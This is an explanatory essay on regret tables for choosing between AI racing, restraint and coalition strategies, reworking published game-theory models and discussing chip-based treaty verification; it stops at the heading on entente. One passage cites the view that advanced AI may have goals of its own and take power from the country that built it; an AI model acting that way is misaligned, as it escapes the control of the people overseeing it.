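# Regret tables for choosing between racing, restraint and coalition strategies in advanced AI when the rival's intentions are unknown

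## What a regret table is and how to read one

A regret table is a tool from decision theory for choosing when the outcome depends partly on facts the chooser does not know. Each row is an option, and each column is a possible situation. Each cell shows how much worse that option turns out than the best option for that situation. Here, the chooser is a country deciding how fast to develop advanced AI, and the unknown is whether its rival, another country, wants to win a race or would rather avoid one.

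The state choosing a strategy, here called the home state, can make two kinds of mistake. It can race against a rival that would gladly have held back, which starts a contest neither side needed and raises the risk of loss of control, meaning that advanced AI escapes human direction and both sides are ruined. It can also hold back against a rival bent on winning, and may then end up at that rival's mercy.

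*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the American version of the choice, between a US-led project to build artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly every mental task) and a control regime that includes China. It also uses a small calculation to show why a state that cares above all about its own survival might build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 per cent, and the chance that China will build one if America does not at 20 per cent. Suppose it also regards a Chinese victory as exactly as bad as loss of control. Building then carries a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome, compared with 20 per cent for abstaining, so the United States builds.

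The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends on the 20 per cent figure. If it were 5 per cent, abstaining would be the better choice. Few people would claim to know within fifteen percentage points how likely a rival government is to act in a given way some years from now, and that government may not yet know what it will do. A regret table is useful here because it lists the kinds of rival the home state might face without assigning a probability to each.

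### From payoffs to regrets

The raw material is a table of payoffs. A payoff, written u(a, s), is the value to the home state of strategy a against a rival of type s. The regret of that strategy against that rival is the best payoff available there minus the payoff of the strategy chosen:

regret(a, s) = [max over b of u(b, s)] − u(a, s)

where b runs through all the strategies on the list, a included. In practice one works down the columns, as TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) instruct: find the largest payoff in a column, subtract every payoff in the column from it, and move on to the next. Every column of the finished table has at least one zero, and no entry is negative.

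Regret measures how much more the best strategy would have earned against the same rival, so a low payoff can carry less regret than a high one. A payoff of 30 carries no regret if no other strategy would have done better against that rival, while a payoff of 70 carries a regret of 25 if the best strategy would have earned 95.

The largest regret in a row is that strategy's maximum regret. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which applies this part of decision theory to AI, describes it as an action's greatest distance from the best choice across all states of the world. The minimax regret rule picks the strategy with the smallest maximum regret. The economist Charles Manski warns that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, which uses only the worst payoff in each row. The two rules pick the same strategy only in special cases, as Manski points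 out in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026).

Before applying any such rule, a chooser can strike out every dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some other single strategy against every rival type. (Manski's definition is slightly broader and allows ties in some columns.) This requires no knowledge of the rival. Decision theorists agree on this step, but choosing among the remaining strategies is hard.

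### Where the rule comes from, and who might want it

The American statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, in a review of a book by Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory. According to Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, the journal had asked for an informal account of Wald's approach rather than just a review, and Savage used the problem of whether to carry an umbrella as an example. Wald's rule was to choose the act whose worst outcome was best. Savage's version compared each act with the best act available in the same state of the world. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, recalls that Wald regarded the change as Savage's invention and was "tentatively sympathetic".

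Savage called the quantity "loss" and disliked "regret", which seemed too charged with emotion and might suggest that the chooser will later learn what it missed. A home state that holds back might never find out what racing would have brought. The name "regret" has stuck, but it refers to the result of a subtraction, whether or not anyone feels regret.

A government might use minimax regret mainly because the usual alternative, weighting each payoff by a probability and choosing the highest average, needs a probability for each type of rival. Manski argues for the rule on the grounds that a decision maker sometimes has no credible way to supply these probabilities and still has to act. Savage gave another reason, which suits a cabinet. In a group whose members want the same things but disagree about the facts, as a jury does, each member has a view of which act is best and how much the group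 would lose by taking another. Minimax regret minimizes what Savage, in the 1951 review that Giocoli quotes, called "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion". If one adviser is certain that the rival is peaceable and another is certain that it is racing, each column of a regret table represents one adviser's opinion, and a row's maximum regret is the most that either would think the government had lost by choosing that row. The TU Delft slides add that the rule suits elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards.

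Savage thought a "categorical defense" of the minimax regret rule was out of the question, and by the 1972 edition he counted minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics. Even in the earlier text, the rule seemed acceptable only if the smallest maximum regret was small compared with what other serious options put at risk, and the possibilities that produced the large regrets were not nearly incredible. Both conditions are worth checking in any regret table before trusting the row selected by the rule.

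### Two games that a race might be

Writers on AI races usually take their payoffs from one of two standard games. In each, two players choose whether to cooperate (hold back) or defect (race). The games differ in their Nash equilibria, which are pairs of moves where neither player would gain by changing only its own.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The game goes back to an experiment in early 1950. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story about prison sentences.

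In a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, each player prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but a hunter who doubts that the other will wait does better to go after a hare. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria, and the players need enough confidence in each other to reach the better one, mutual cooperation.

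Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because racing risks a great-power war, loss of control, and a concentration of power that could end democracy even in the country that wins. If they are right, a state that was sure its rival was holding back would not want to race.

### A worked example

They illustrate the claim with four payoffs: 10 for mutual cooperation, 2 for exploiting a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. The table below shows the home state's payoffs.

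| Payoff to the home state | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | 0 |
| Defect | 2 | 1 |
| Best available | 10 | 1 |

Subtracting each payoff from the best in its column gives the regrets.

| Regret | Rival cooperates | Rival defects | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Defect | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Neither strategy is dominated, since each is best in one column. The home state's maximum regret is 1 if it cooperates and 8 if it defects, so minimax regret picks cooperating. Maximin would pick defecting, because the worst payoff from defecting is 1 and the worst from cooperating is 0. The table also comfortably passes the first of Savage's tests, since 1 is small compared with 8.

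Applying the rule requires no probabilities, but the regrets can be used to work out how likely the rival must be to cooperate for cooperation to be the better choice. A home state that wanted the highest average payoff should cooperate if it puts that chance above one in nine. At one in nine, the expected regret from cooperating (8/9 × 1) equals the expected regret from not cooperating (1/9 × 8). If mutual cooperation were worth only 5, the threshold would rise to one in four. Katzke and Futerman make the more general point that the wider the gap between the good equilibrium and the bad one, the less trust a state needs before cooperating, and so the less reliable its means of checking on the rival have to be.

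Savage's version of the rule lets the chooser randomise. For an even-money bet on an event of unknown probability, taking the bet and refusing it each carry a maximum regret of 1, and tossing a fair coin to decide lowers the maximum expected regret to 1/2. In the table above, cooperating with probability 8/9 would lower it from 1 to 8/9. But a government can hardly decide at random whether to race for superintelligence, and the gain here is slight, so it makes sense to compare the strategies without randomising between them.

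### Checking each cell against its story

The payoffs above differ slightly from those Katzke and Futerman printed. Their cell for "row player cooperates, column player defects" is 2,0, and the opposite cell is 0,2. By the usual convention, the first number in a cell is the row player's payoff, so a state that holds back while its rival races would do better than the rival, getting 2 to the rival's 0.

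They cannot have meant this, because they write that if one player defects, the other does better to defect too. On this reading, cooperating beats defecting in both columns (10 against 0, and 2 against 1), so defecting is a dominated strategy and mutual cooperation is the only Nash equilibrium, which leaves no dilemma and no need for trust. The table fits the text only if the second number in each cell is the row player's payoff, as in the worked example.

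The slip is easy to miss because it doesn't change the final choice. With the payoffs as printed, the maximum regret is 0 for cooperating and 10 for defecting, so the rule still picks cooperating, even though the payoffs describe a different situation from the intended one. Readers can catch the slip by turning every cell into a sentence ("the home state holds back, the rival races, and the home state gets 0") and checking whether that outcome really is better or worse for the home state than the others in the same column.

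A payoff can also be ranked correctly but have the wrong size, and that can change the choice. Suppose exploiting a cooperator, that is, winning against a restrained rival, were worth 9.5 instead of 2. The game is still a trust dilemma, because mutual cooperation is worth 10. But the regret of defecting against a cooperator falls from 8 to 0.5, while the regret of cooperating with a defector stays at 1, so minimax regret now picks defecting. Katzke and Futerman say that their analysis holds even if states prefer mutual restraint only mildly. That is true of the equilibria, but not of a state that must choose alone, without knowing its rival's intentions, and minimizes its largest regret. With the other payoffs unchanged, such a state switches to defecting once exploiting a cooperator is worth more than 9. If the figure is 12, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting carries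 no regret in either column.

### Why the ends of the scale are free

Numbers like 10 and 2 have no natural unit, which may seem to make the whole exercise arbitrary. It does so less than one might fear. Add the same constant k to every payoff and it cancels, because it appears both in the best payoff and in the payoff subtracted from it. Multiply every payoff by the same positive number c and every regret grows by that factor, which leaves the order of the maximum regrets as it was:

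[max over b of (c × u(b, s) + k)] − (c × u(a, s) + k) = c × regret(a, s)

Multiplying every payoff in the worked example by 10 turns the maximum regrets of 1 and 8 into 10 and 80, and cooperating still minimizes maximum regret. Adding a different constant to each column also leaves the choice unchanged, because minimax regret depends only on differences between payoffs within a state of the world, as Puppe and Schlag (2007) point out in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*. But multiplying only one column changes how regrets compare across rivals, which can change the choice.

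The natural fixed points here are loss of control at 0 and a safe win for the home state at 100. Placing the other outcomes between them takes judgement. A cell may also contain a gamble. If a strategy brings a safe win nine times in ten and loss of control otherwise, its payoff is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0, or 90. A home state can estimate that technical risk without assigning probabilities to its rival's intentions.

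No published regret table appears to compare racing, conditional and unconditional restraint, and a coalition of allied democracies across several types of rival. The payoffs for such a table have to come from stated assumptions, so they are illustrations of the method, not estimates.

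## Regret in published two-strategy models of an AI race

Game theorists who model an AI race usually give each side two moves, holding back or racing, and assign payoffs to every combination. Those payoffs are enough to build a small regret table, with the home state's moves as rows and the rival's as columns. *Iterated Regret Minimization* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) applied Savage's rule to games in this way. A player who uses the rule makes no assumption about how the other player reasons.

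The modellers mostly look for equilibria, which are properties of a pair of moves, but a government choosing alone doesn't know what its rival will do. In three recent models, the danger has to be considerably greater for the regret rule to favour restraint than for mutual restraint to become an equilibrium.

### A cost that both sides pay

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) imagine two identical countries. Exactly one will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that diverts resources from reducing risk.

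The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country gets there first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which covers misuse, conflict between great powers and loss of control.

To shorten the payoff formulas, let m = (A + B)/2, the value of an even contest, and g = (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from accelerating past a cautious rival, before subtracting the cost.

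| Payoff to the home state | Rival cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | m | m − g − c |
| Acceleration | m + g − c | m − c |

If g is larger than c, acceleration is the better reply to either move, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger than g, caution is the better reply to caution, so mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game and argue that the two countries could reach the better equilibrium only if each could verify the other's actions.

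The regrets, for c above g, are as follows.

| Regret | Rival cautious | Rival accelerates | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | 0 | g | g |
| Acceleration | c − g | 0 | c − g |

Caution has the smaller maximum regret when g is less than c − g, that is, when c is more than 2g. The shared cost above which the regret rule favours caution is therefore twice the cost above which mutual caution is an equilibrium.

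An invented example illustrates costs between the two thresholds. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, m is 60 and g is 0.2 × 80 = 16, so the thresholds are 16 and 32. At a cost of 24, mutual caution is worth 60 to each country and mutual acceleration 36. Both countries would much prefer mutual caution, and neither would want to abandon it. Yet the regret rule picks acceleration, because accelerating when the rival is cautious gives up only 8 (52 instead of 60), while being cautious when the rival accelerates gives up 16 (20 instead of 36). At a cost of 40, the regret of acceleration rises to 24 while that of caution stays at 16, so the rule picks caution.

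The cost c does not affect the regret of caution, because once the rival accelerates the home state pays c whatever it does. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions they would like to relax, since two countries cutting corners may well be more dangerous than one. If acceleration by both added another 8 to the cost, caution's regret against an accelerating rival would fall from 16 to 8, and the regret rule would switch to caution at a cost of 24 instead of 32. If it added 16 or more, caution would be at least as good as acceleration in both columns once c passed 16, and the gap between the thresholds would disappear.

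### A contest with a catastrophe at the end

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. In its model, each of two states either races or pauses. A pause is a temporary period of maximum caution, after which one state still wins. If two evenly matched states both pause, each has a 50% chance of supremacy, and the contest is safe.

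A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a catastrophe, and C can be larger than 1. The chance of catastrophe is zero if the winner paused and 15 per cent if it raced, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

A contest function turns a lead in capability into a chance of winning. When both states make the same move, the frontrunner wins with probability

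1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. With no lead the chance is one half. With a small σ, even a slight lead is nearly decisive. Racing against a state that pauses has the same effect as an extra lead of 0.15, the amount of safety given up. For evenly matched states with σ = 0.1, this raises the racer's chance of winning from 50 per cent to 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 82 per cent.

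Depending on the values, the model produces one of four "worlds":

- Safe Harmony, where both states pause.
- Preemption, where the only equilibrium is a race.
- Trust, where a mutual pause and a mutual race are both equilibria.
- Subversion, where the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

At parity, with W = 1 (the loser gets nothing) and σ = 0.1, the payoffs to the home state are these:

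| Payoff to the home state | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | 0.182 − 0.123C |
| Race | 0.695 − 0.123C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

In the lower left cell, for example, the home state races while its rival pauses. It wins 82 per cent of the time and keeps control in 85 per cent of those wins, which gives 0.695. The other 15 per cent of its wins end in catastrophe, an overall probability of 0.123.

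Pausing becomes the best reply to a pause when C exceeds about 1.59, and racing remains the best reply to racing until C reaches about 8.86. Between those values, the two states are in the Trust world, where the regret of racing against a state that pauses is 0.123C − 0.195 and the regret of pausing against a state that races is 0.243 − 0.027C. The regret rule therefore chooses racing below a C of about 2.92 and pausing above it. At a C of 2, both states would prefer a mutual pause, but the maximum regret is about 0.19 for pausing and 0.05 for racing.

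Roussel and colleagues map the worlds for three combinations of W and σ. The same calculation at parity for each combination gives the following values of C.

| Setting | A mutual pause becomes an equilibrium | Regret switches to pausing | A mutual race stops being an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 2.92 | 8.86 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 2.16 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.74 | 5.91 |

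More uncertainty about the technology favours the pause, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage. A smaller prize favours it too. The paper reports both findings, and they also hold under the regret rule.

A single number in the model sets both how dangerous racing is and how much faster it is. Doubling the risk from 15 to 30 per cent also raises the racer's chance of beating a paused rival from 82 to 95 per cent. As a result, the catastrophe cost at which a mutual race stops being an equilibrium rises from 8.86 to about 21, even though racing has become twice as dangerous. The regret switch falls, as expected, from 2.92 to about 1.56. The model assumes this proportion between risk and speed, but whether it holds is an empirical question.

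The best strategy also depends on how close the rivals are. With a lead of 0.2 (and W = 1, σ = 0.1), the frontrunner does better to pause whatever the laggard does once C exceeds about 1.35. Racing is then dominated, so the frontrunner does not need the regret rule. The laggard still does better to race past a paused frontrunner until C reaches about 3.56. Between those two values the outcome is Subversion, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races because one is ahead of the other, even though both governments agree completely about the danger.

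### When doom is nine times as bad as winning is good

A philosophy teacher's post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), disputes the common argument that America cannot stop because China will not. It quotes Hunter Ash, who holds that deterrence cannot work with AI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", but in the post's model a much lower chance is enough to make restraint an equilibrium.

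If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes and the payoff is zero. Winning and losing have equal and opposite payoffs. If both build, each has an even chance of being first, and only the winner's AI matters, because it can defeat or prevent any other. The probability that the winner loses control of its AI is p. In one of the post's examples, doom is nine times as bad as winning is good.

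On a scale where loss of control is 0 and a safe win is 100, these values are 90 for a mutual pause and 80 for a safe win by the rival.

| Payoff to the home state | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 90 | 80(1 − p) |
| Build | 100(1 − p) | 90(1 − p) |

Below a risk of 10 per cent, building is the better reply to either move, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 10 per cent, 100(1 − p) is less than 90, so pausing is the best reply to a pause and the game is a stag hunt. In that range, building has a regret of 100p − 10 if the rival pauses, and pausing has a regret of 10(1 − p) if the rival builds. The two are equal when 110p = 20, so a state following the regret rule switches from building to pausing at a risk of 2/11, or about 18 per cent. At 15 per cent, the regrets are 5 for building and 8.5 for pausing, so the state still builds. If doom were 99 times as bad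 as winning is good, the thresholds would be 1 per cent and just under 2 per cent.

The post correctly points out that the start of the stag hunt does not depend on how bad it is to lose, so Ash's fear of ending up at the mercy of a rival can never turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But the fear does affect the regret rule. If a safe win for the rival were worth 50 to the home state instead of 80, the rule would switch to pausing at 28 per cent. If it were worth nothing, as bad as doom, the rule would switch at 40 per cent. The stag hunt would begin at 10 per cent in both cases. An official who dreads defeat can therefore accept the post's mathematics and still be reluctant to hold back first.

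The assumption that only the winner's AI matters also favours racing. In a reply to a reader, the author notes that if the loser's AI could also cause doom, pausing might be the better move whatever the rival did. If either side's AI is enough to cause doom, and each fails independently with probability p, a mutual race is worth 90(1 − p)². Once p exceeds 1/9, or about 11 per cent, pausing is the better reply even to a rival that builds. The regret rule switches to pausing at about 10.5 per cent, almost as soon as the stag hunt begins.

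### Why the regret rule lags behind

The lag occurs because the two regrets start at different levels. At the exact point where mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, the home state is indifferent between racing and holding back if the rival holds back, so racing carries no regret in that case, while holding back still carries substantial regret if the rival races. As the danger grows, the regret from racing rises from zero and only later exceeds the regret from being left behind. The lag disappears only if being left behind carries no regret by the time mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, which is roughly what happens when a second racer adds enough danger of its own.

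Game theorists have a name for the equilibrium that the regret rule selects. As *Playing it Safe* (2023) explains, in a symmetric two-by-two coordination game, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the best choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to make either move. Write "hold" and "race" for the home state's moves and "holds" and "races" for the rival's. When both equilibria exist, the regret rule picks restraint if

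u(hold, holds) − u(race, holds) > u(race, races) − u(hold, races)

Moving one term across each way gives

u(hold, holds) + u(hold, races) > u(race, holds) + u(race, races)

Halving both sides makes each an average payoff at even odds, so minimax regret and risk dominance pick the same action in these games. A state that uses minimax regret to avoid putting a probability on its rival's behaviour still acts as if that probability were one half. With three or more columns, the two methods can pick different actions.

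In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country that maximizes its average payoff should be cautious if it puts the chance of a cautious rival above g/c. With g at 16, that threshold is two-thirds when the cost c is 24, one-half when it is 32 and 40 per cent when it is 40. At a cost of 24, the regret rule favours accelerating, but a government with good intelligence that its rival was holding back could reasonably hold back too.

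Halpern and Pass analyze a coordination game in which two players get k each if both choose one action, 1 each if both choose the other, and nothing if they choose differently. For any k above 1, minimizing regret leads both to the better equilibrium. The race models have worse outcomes because the payoffs for choosing differently are unequal. A state that races while its rival holds back does fairly well, and the rival does worst of all.

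Risk dominance matters for prediction as well as advice. *Playing it Safe* describes a result that Carlsson and van Damme proved in 1993. If each player observes the payoffs with a small private error, repeatedly striking out dominated strategies leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium as the error shrinks towards zero. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint could therefore end up racing if racing is risk-dominant, because neither can be quite sure how the other sees the stakes.

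Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, found a similar gap in a model of many developers who copy whichever behaviour is most successful. In a short race where ignoring safety makes a developer one and a half times as fast, everyone would be better off working safely once the risk of a setback passed 33 per cent. But unsafe development kept spreading until the risk reached 78 per cent, when safe work became risk-dominant. Han and colleagues call the range between these thresholds the dilemma zone, the only part of the short race where they think unsafe work needs regulation. Their percentages are not directly comparable with those in the LessWrong post, because a setback in their main model wipes out only the unsafe developer's own gains.

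None of this helps where restraint is not an equilibrium. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, so mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. In a regret table for that game, sabotage would have zero regret in both columns. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, and each makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

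### What does not fit in two rows

Besides simply racing or holding back, a government can hold back until it finds that its rival has started racing, and then race too. A one-shot game cannot include this strategy, because neither side sees the other's move in time to respond. Abraham and colleagues add it in a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and each round also yields some return on the AI built so far. Both countries start cautiously, and if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. Mutual caution can last if it yields higher returns than mutual acceleration and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any single round.

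The benefit of adding a conditional strategy seems to depend on the length of the race. Han and colleagues include developers who begin safely and then copy their opponent's last move. In a short race, adding them made no difference to when safe work took over. In a long race with weak inspection, they held out against unsafe developers over a wider range of risks than developers who were always safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment with human players in a race of this kind. Raising the maximum risk to the player from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often players chose unsafe development. What the opponent did and who was ahead mattered more, and a table with fixed rows cannot show these effects.

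A coalition is also hard to fit in because Roussel and colleagues' model could represent it only as a larger lead, which lets the frontrunner pause. But allies that pool their research and deny a rival the chips it needs change several things at once, including the danger of the race, the rival's chances and the cost of running the alliance, so a coalition needs its own row in the regret table.

The columns are also too coarse. "Rival holds back" covers both a rival that would hold back whatever the home state did and one that would start racing as soon as the home state did. Against the second kind, the home state cannot race alone, because racing starts a mutual race. In Abraham and colleagues' example with a cost of 24, caution against such a rival is worth 60 and acceleration 36, so acceleration carries a regret of 24 instead of 8. Caution carries a regret of 16 against a rival that accelerates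 regardless, so caution is now the choice under the regret rule.

The table below repeats the calculation for each model with a rival that copies the home state's move in time instead of one that simply holds back.

| Model and measure of danger | Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium | Regret switches, rival's move fixed | Regret switches, rival copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues, shared cost c | 16 | 32 | 16 |
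| Roussel and colleagues, catastrophe cost C | 1.59 | 2.92 | 0.94 |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, risk p | 10% | 18% | 10% |

In every model, the case for restraint becomes much stronger if the restrained rival would respond to the home state's racing by racing too. It would have to respond quickly, because a rival that noticed too late would be in the same position as one that never noticed. A rival that held back only while inspectors were watching would fit neither column, because the payoff from trusting it would depend on how good the inspectors were.

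## Defining the strategies that form the rows

Each row in a regret table must specify the home state's first move, what it watches for, and how it responds to what it sees. Game theorists call such a complete plan a "strategy". "Hold back" is only an opening move, and its payoff depends on what comes next. In the earlier example with a shared cost of 24, holding back against a rival that accelerates is worth 20 if the home state never reacts but 36 if it immediately accelerates too, so nobody can fill in the cell unless the row specifies the response.

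"Mutual restraint" cannot be a row because it is an outcome that requires both governments, and the home state controls only one. A row with that name would put the payoff of mutual restraint (80 in the later tables) in the column for a rival that races regardless, where mutual restraint cannot occur. The strategy that simply aims at mutual restraint is unconditional restraint, in which the home state holds back, trusts its rival to do the same and has no plan to resume.

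| Row | First move | What the home state watches | If it sees the rival hold back | If it sees the rival race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Develops AI as fast as it can, alone | Nothing that would change its pace | Keeps racing | Keeps racing |
| Unconditional restraint | Holds back | Nothing that would change its pace | Keeps holding back | Keeps holding back |
| Conditional restraint | Holds back within agreed limits | Whether the rival keeps to the limits | Keeps holding back | Races |
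| Entente | Forms a coalition, seeks a lead and denies the rival chips | The size of the lead and the rival's answer to its terms | Keeps the lead and offers a share of the benefits | Keeps the lead, goes on denying chips and leaves the offer open |

Because the home state does not know the rival's type, each rule can depend only on things the home state can see, such as the discovery of a hidden data centre or a reply to an offer.

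### Racing

The best reason to race is that a small lead might become permanent. Once AI systems can do AI research, each generation speeds up work on the next, and the leading country may extend its lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues against a race for dominance but accepts that the first mover's advantage might last for years or even indefinitely.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was one of the best-known voices on racing in 2024. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark called Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* influential that year, and *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) cites its argument that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. A looser version of the case for racing opposes any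 requirements on American AI companies, because these might slow innovation and let China win.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a Manhattan Project would invite attack, because satellites could easily spot the site and China would have good reason to disable it before it produced a superweapon or a catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that argues for a global halt, objects to such a project because it expects advanced AI to have goals of its own, so that a country could win the race and then lose power to the system it had built (*Summary: AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2026).

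The tables below include the probability p that an all-out race ends in loss of control. They leave out the danger that a rival attacks the project, so they make racing look somewhat better than it should.

### Unconditional restraint

Public calls to stop seem to belong in this row, but most of the detailed proposals belong in the next one. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Neither condition depends on what a rival does, so a single state that followed the statement exactly would be practising unconditional restraint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a group at MIRI on how a ban might operate, instead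 proposes a treaty with inspections, because a halt by the cautious countries alone would leave everyone else free to continue.

Tegmark comes closer to arguing for unconditional restraint. He proposes that each country set binding safety standards for AI, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and let companies sell any AI tool that meets them. AGI would not meet them because nobody can yet show how to control it, so its developers would have to wait. A government would do this in its own interest, "not as a favor to other nations".

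The reasoning depends on distinguishing an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from what Tegmark calls a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. A state in a suicide race has nothing to gain by starting again after its rival cheats, so it needs no plan to resume. This assumes that AGI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it. If China had even a fair chance of building AGI that it could control, holding back regardless of what China does might let it win safely. Tegmark expects China to adopt standards for its own reasons, and does not say what to do if it doesn't.

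Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that if every company in the democracies slowed or stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. Scher and colleagues want a halt, but they also think that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. Hendrycks and colleagues add that armed forces want the same capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a halt under a moratorium.

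### Conditional restraint

Under conditional restraint, the home state holds back as long as it can verify that its rival is doing the same, and races once it finds that the rival is not. The strategy has five steps, any of which can fail. Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, that covers most of what this strategy would need. They argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence with human values and that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. Governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, such as those in the nuclear industry.

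**Agreeing limits.** The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. Such limits go out of date because better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run too small to need approval could match one at today's ban threshold in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on algorithms, which is harder to define and police. They concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

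**Verifying** mostly means keeping track of chips. Inspectors would have to find existing chips, follow new ones from the factory and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a proposed safeguard, a secure processor attached to each AI chip that could prove how the chip had been used. A cheat might compromise the manufacturing, divert chips to a secret data centre, tamper with installed chips or stockpile chips made without the safeguard.

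Random testing catches large frauds much more easily than small ones. If inspectors closely test one chip in a thousand and never miss a compromised one, their chance of catching a batch of n compromised chips is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

The chance of detection is 63 per cent for 1,000 chips, the figure Aarne and Petrie give. It rises above 99 per cent for 5,000 chips and falls to about 10 per cent for 100. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so the odds favour the inspectors there, but smuggling a finished model out of the system might take only one compromised device.

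Counting chips would not detect secret research. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so intelligence agencies could monitor and interview them. But a breakthrough might come with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was by itself worth about two years of progress. They also expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. A false alarm would lead the home state to race against a rival that had kept its word.

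Someone has to judge whether the evidence amounts to a violation. Under the draft, the United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's governing council, so the accused country would help judge its own case. In practice, each government would probably decide for itself, using its own intelligence, and one that valued the agreement would be tempted to explain away weak evidence.

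**Resuming.** In this row the home state responds to a violation by racing, which departs from the draft. Scher and colleagues would respond with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then with efforts to disrupt the offending project. They recognise that leaders might end up weighing the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They do not settle that question, but a regret table needs an answer in advance. The home state would start late, and its chance of still winning is written as f in the tables. The draft lets existing chips stay in use, which would help both a cheat to move fast and the home state to restart. If both sides had scrapped their chips and the factories that make them, a new attempt might take a decade or more.

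The trigger for conditional restraint is evidence about the rival, but in some proposals it is evidence about the technology. MIRI, for example, wants governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technical and legal means to halt AI development, which they could use after a disaster or even before one. A state that developed AI at full speed until such evidence appeared would be following the racing rule up to that point.

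Critics mostly attack enforcement. Hendrycks and colleagues call a treaty without verification toothless, and expect states to break their promises unless someone threatens force. Amodei sees no meaningful way to enforce a halt on authoritarian countries. These objections matter most for a rival that would cheat if it thought it could get away with it. The tables use a separate symbol, d, for the chance that verification keeps such a rival honest.

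### Entente

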